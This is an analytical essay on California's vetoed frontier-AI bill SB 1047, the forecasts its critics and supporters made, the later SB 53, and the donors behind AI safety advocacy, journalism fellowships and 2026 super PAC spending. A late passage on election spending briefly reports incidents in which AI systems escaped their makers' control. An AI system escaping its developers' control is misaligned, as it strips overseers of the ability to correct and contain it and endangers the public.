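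Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), called the requirements "not onerous" and denied that they would create exorbitant costs for startups. But the committee also proposed abolishing the limited duty exemption, the basis for Mowshowitz's prediction that the burden would shrink as more models proved safe. Its plan put the Frontier Model Division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models and let the division change the computing threshold starting in 2027. Chau's warning that officials could alter the standards was therefore partly right, though the $100 million minimum could change only through new legislation.

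In August the legislature removed the division. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the nine-member board that remained could adjust the computing thresholds and issue rules for audits, but developers did not have to follow its safety guidance. Chau complained in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that the legislature had eliminated the division "in name only" by renaming it a board. But the June plan already had a board with the division beneath it, so the change was more than a new name, and making the guidance optional took away much of the division's power. Still, supporters who advertised the division's elimination left out that the board kept some regulatory powers.

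Chau acknowledged that the bill had "genuinely improved" on criminal liability, and said it would now only fine researchers enough to bankrupt an individual or small company. By then it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to fine-tune, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank. Few individuals or small companies spend that much. The legislature had dropped a penalty for lying on a certificate, but Chau presented the change as proof that people could once have been arrested under the bill for publishing open models.

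Ball argued in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the amendments left the bill's basic structure in place. Unelected officials would still write vague guidelines, he said, and developers would still be liable for crimes that other people committed. Some who wanted stricter rules were disappointed too. An article in Tech Policy Press complained that the Attorney General could now sue only after a model caused harm, and compared this to waiting for an oil spill before holding a negligent driller to account.

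The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), he objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". This objection is closer to Chau's complaint about weak evidence than to his warnings about jail or a hostile agency. But Newsom convened a group of experts to design a better framework rather than leave frontier AI alone.

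### Chau's forecast and the law that followed

The veto kept the bill from taking effect, so most predictions about it will never be tested. Chau's forecast about its coverage can be partly checked. He predicted that the bill would probably cover at least one model within a year and a wide range of models in roughly four years. The one-year prediction was hardly controversial, since Alexander also expected GPT-5 to qualify. The four-year period ends in 2028. Companies rarely disclose how much computing they use, so any current count of models above 10^26 operations depends on outside estimates.

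Even if the forecast about computing proves right, the cost test weakens Chau's conclusion that cheaper computing would bring smaller companies under the bill. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and computing power per dollar doubles every two to three years. By 2028 the same training run would cost between $25 million and $40 million, too little for the bill to cover it. A developer would need about two and a half to four times as many operations to reach $100 million. Falling prices would therefore have let smaller companies use more computing power before the law applied to them.

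California's next attempt, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers that pass a computing threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release. Smaller developers that pass the threshold have to publish less. The committee called SB 53 narrower than SB 1047 and a "light-touch" approach. Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that AI companies opposed it anyway. OpenAI compared it to the state environmental law often blamed for slowing housing construction.

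If California's AI industry continues to thrive under SB 53, that will be evidence against the view that any state regulation of frontier AI would ruin it, but much weaker evidence about Chau's predictions. He objected above all to holding developers responsible for what others did with their models, whereas SB 53 relies on disclosure. Its revenue test also spares the startups he expected SB 1047 to crush. In 2024 Alexander offered to bet that if SB 1047 passed, no large AI company would leave California, Meta would not soon stop releasing open models, and compliance would not take up a large share of anyone's budget. Because the bill was vetoed, none of these predictions could be tested.

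## Who funds AI safety advocacy and how much influence it has

Chau thought a bill he considered harmful had come so close to becoming law because of donors. That is true only if the donors funded the people behind the bill, the money changed what those people believed or how many others heard them, and lawmakers acted differently as a result. Grant records can settle only whether the donors funded them.

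The advocates addressed most of their replies on this subject to other critics, including David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, who made a similar charge in 2025.

### Who paid the Center for AI Safety

In his summer 2024 post on From the New World, Chau called CAIS an "SBF-funded doomersayer non-profit", using Sam Bankman-Fried's initials.

Moskovitz, the other donor he named, did fund CAIS through Open Philanthropy, which gave it $5.2 million in late 2022, according to Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The grant came more than a year before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047, so it shows that Moskovitz helped build up one of the bill's sponsors, but not that he paid for the campaign. Neither Chau nor Scott Alexander specified whether the sponsor was CAIS itself or an affiliated lobbying group, which matters because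 American law limits how much a charity may lobby.

Chau cited no sum or document to support the label "SBF-funded", and the size of any FTX grant to CAIS has not been verified. FTX collapsed in 2022, so it could not have been paying for a campaign in 2024, though earlier gifts could have helped CAIS grow. By 2024 most readers would have known Bankman-Fried as a convicted fraudster, so the label was damaging regardless of when any money was given.

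Chau also wrote that CAIS "believes AI research is likely to lead to human extinction". The signatories of CAIS's 2023 statement, including Moskovitz, agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement gave no probability, so someone could sign it while thinking extinction unlikely. Individual CAIS staff members may well be more pessimistic, but the statement does not establish what Chau claimed. "Extremist" is a matter of judgment, though the label fits awkwardly with a statement that some leading figures in the AI industry also signed.

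The same questions apply to Chau's side. American law does not require a 501(c)(4) such as AFTF to name its donors publicly, and AFTF's funding sources have not been checked either.

### How the SB 1047 campaign began

After the veto, Alexander gave the supporters' account of the bill on Astral Codex Ten, relying largely on anonymous people who had worked for it. He did not mention Chau. He traced the bill to a former girlfriend of his, who explained AI risk to Wiener, and to salons Wiener had been attending in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI.

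Three organizations then co-sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop and promote it. One was CAIS, and Alexander supposed it provided technical expertise. Its founder, Dan Hendrycks, also advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety. According to Alexander, Hendrycks gave away about $20 million of stock in an AI company after opponents called his stake a conflict of interest. Another sponsor, Encode Justice, was a youth organization founded by teenagers. The third, Economic Security Project Action, was a progressive nonprofit with no particular connection to effective altruism. It wanted a public computing cluster for academics and others who could not afford their own, and the sponsors combined that idea with the safety rules.

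The coalition grew after the bill was introduced. Musk endorsed it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members worried mainly about AI copying their voices and taking their jobs. Dean Ball noted that some of the actors supported the bill even though they dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. In a poll worded jointly by supporters and opponents, Californians favored the bill by 62 to 25 percent. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to support it after the legislature adopted some of Anthropic's suggestions.

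This group is broader than the one Chau described, and parts of it had their own reasons for support, independent of effective-altruist donors. But Alexander did not discuss who paid for the sponsors' work. His account is stronger evidence against the idea that a few donors produced all the support than against the claim that they funded some of it.

### Whether the money buys opinions

Sacks took the accusation further in November 2025, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with AI risk. She traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Her total of more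 than $1 billion covers efforts to study existential risk from AI as well as to reduce it, so it includes much research that is not advocacy.

Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the donations had worked. In it, 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries also differ in their press, politics and economies, and the poll cannot separate the effect of donations from the effects of those differences.

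Open Philanthropy responded in a statement to Fortune that technology had greatly improved human life, that AI had enormous potential and some unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work on managing those risks. This corrected the impression that the group opposes technology, but the group did not address whether its grants had changed public opinion.

Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, answered that point more directly. He told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the billionaires talk about extinction. If donors had manufactured the public's distrust, the public would probably share more of their fear of extinction. He also argued that a risk does not become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. Neither reply was addressed to Chau, but Adelstein's second argument also applies to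 Chau's claims. CAIS's funding is a reason to check its arguments carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong.

Some grantmakers held their views long before the grants Chau complained about. Luke Muehlhauser, who has overseen Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, has thought since 2010 that if anyone built superintelligence under conditions close to today's, it would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He adds that he is less sure when he takes other people's opinions into account. He has also rejected the idea that his team funds only one political side, saying that it searched for years for promising right-of-center groups and found few, though millions of dollars were available.

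Other effective altruists thought this made the funding sound too open. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center advocacy. One critic guessed that an organization could also hurt its chances of a grant by criticizing Moskovitz publicly. If so, a donor can affect what people are willing to say without changing what they believe.

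But recipients have often acted independently of their funders. CSET, the Georgetown center, got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy, including $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. It saw early signs of diminishing returns from larger models, though, which put it closer to Chau on that question than to many advocates. OpenAI received $30 million for safety work in 2017 and opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Open Philanthropy also gave prize money to essayists who were more skeptical of AI risk than its own judges.

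On this evidence, funders seem more likely to be choosing people who already agree with them than bribing people to agree. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy invited fellowship applications from people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also promised ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Funding people who already agree is still a form of influence, because it lets them work full time on a cause that others have to pursue in their spare time.

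Critics on the other side of the regulatory debate from Chau suspected Moskovitz of a financial motive because he had invested in Anthropic in 2021. The Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji, who wanted lawmakers to do more about bias, misinformation and privacy, feared that the licensing rules Moskovitz's grantees favored would entrench companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Chau makes much the same prediction. Moskovitz said that any return on the investment would go to his philanthropy. An Open Philanthropy spokesman, Mike Levine, argued that rules for the most advanced models would mainly burden the richest developers and give smaller ones an advantage. Several experts told Politico that he was wrong about who would bear the burden.

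### The Guardian claim and the Tarbell Center

In September 2026, Chau wrote on X that all six participants in a Guardian article, including its journalist and publisher, were paid by "AI Doomer megadonors". The claim is unchecked, and checking it would require identifying the article and tracing the income of each of the six.

Some Guardian journalism on AI does have the kind of connection he described. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters it places in newsrooms, including the Guardian's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell names Open Philanthropy as its largest donor. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have each given it between $100,000 and $1 million. Tarbell's program grew from seven fellows in 2024 to sixteen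 in 2025.

These donors could therefore be funding a Guardian journalist's salary, but the program's existence is not proof that they funded this journalist's, and it provides no information about the other five people. "Paid by" could also describe very different arrangements. A researcher whose university has a grant from Open Philanthropy depends on it less than someone whose whole salary comes from Open Philanthropy.

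Responding to the Examiner rather than to Chau, Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said that the center keeps "strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" and that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy from Tarbell. Tarbell also says it selects applicants for their journalism and their understanding of AI, regardless of ideology.

The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' published work and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. That is to be expected of reporters hired to cover AI, and the Examiner did not compare them with other reporters on the same beat. Many of their stories were about deepfakes, chatbots that might encourage self-harm, and the electricity that data centers use. These stories somewhat weaken Adelstein's argument, because they show that money from donors worried about extinction also pays for reporting on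 more immediate harms that ordinary people fear.

A Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the Future of Life Institute. NBC disclosed that the institute helped fund Tarbell, which paid the reporter, so readers could judge the story with that in mind.

The clearest effect is on the amount of AI coverage. NBC announced large layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow, whose salary was paid by another organization, had started work. Even a completely independent reporter adds coverage that a shrinking newsroom might not have paid for, and the donors choose the subject by funding it. More money is coming. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement was funding coverage of AI.

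### Whether the money changed policy

The donors gained access in Washington. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks. By the fall of 2023, fellows were working for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Richard Blumenthal, and others had gone to federal departments and congressional committees. Open Philanthropy told prospective fellows that they might help draft legislation.

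Federal law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, but Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. The senators' staff said the senators made their own decisions. Young's office said its fellow worked mostly on biotechnology.

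Chau offered the Senate roadmap led by Chuck Schumer as an alternative to SB 1047. But Schumer's three chief lieutenants on AI, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, each had a Horizon fellow in the office in 2023. Either the fellows had little effect on the roadmap or their work was compatible with a document Chau liked. Neither possibility fits well with his account of donors steering politicians toward extreme rules.

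Some people in the donors' network pressed for strict rules. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million that month for research on AI risk. Alstott stressed in an email that the plan was not a RAND report, and a RAND spokesman said that Open Philanthropy's money did not influence RAND's recommendations. Such access did not produce a licensing law. In September 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described politicians as busy with things other than passing AI bills.

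The campaign in California got further. SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 49 to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Alexander blamed wealthy opponents with better connections. He pointed to the investor Ron Conway, who apparently lobbied against the bill and had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. Alexander was on the losing side and was guessing at Newsom's motives, and Newsom gave other reasons. Still, the veto shows that the advocates' donors could not get the bill enacted, even with support from the legislature and, according to the jointly worded poll, most of the public. California later adopted a disclosure law that gave the advocates part of what they had wanted.

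By 2026 both sides were spending openly on elections. Leading the Future was set up in 2025 to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million in backing from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, Conway, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but cannot give money to candidates. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in mid-October that it had spent $28.4 million, had more than $20 million left and had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff protested. *Transformer*, the newsletter Hashim and Irwin write for, had reportedly helped to provoke the protests.

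The advocates' committees were growing. Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported, and Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener's campaign for Congress. These amounts total $8.2 million, the same amount Leading the Future spent against a single candidate, Alex Bores of New York. They leave out some earlier spending, so the comparison is incomplete, but they do not show that the safety side had outspent its opponents overall.

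The spending achieved less than either side might have hoped. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future also spent $200,000 on a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin attributed the group's troubles largely to voters who wanted regulation, especially after a series of incidents in which AI systems had escaped their makers' control. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recounted in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention also jumped in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fears of human extinction and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Their article appeared in the newsletter of CAIS, which has an interest in the subject, but the resignation and the executives' statements were public.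 Donors may have helped advocates make use of such moments, but the spending doesn't show how much less regulation voters would have wanted without those donors.

Sacks suspects that opinion is being manufactured, and similar allegations have been made against the industry's allies. Obsolete reported that journalists had connected Build American AI, a group on Leading the Future's side, to two X accounts that posed as opponents of each other. One was named "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", posed as an AI safety supporter and posted violent rhetoric. Leading the Future had earlier blamed an outside vendor for using a platform that smeared the industry's critics, and said it had ended the relationship.

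The donors are changing. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic now give to committees that favor regulation, and many have pledged shares to charity. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a critical article, estimated that those pledges could be worth well over $100 billion if the companies go public at high enough prices. Much of the money would probably pass through a few grantmakers, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Chau's description of a movement that depends on Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried would then be out of date, but a small number of people might still decide which advocates get funded.
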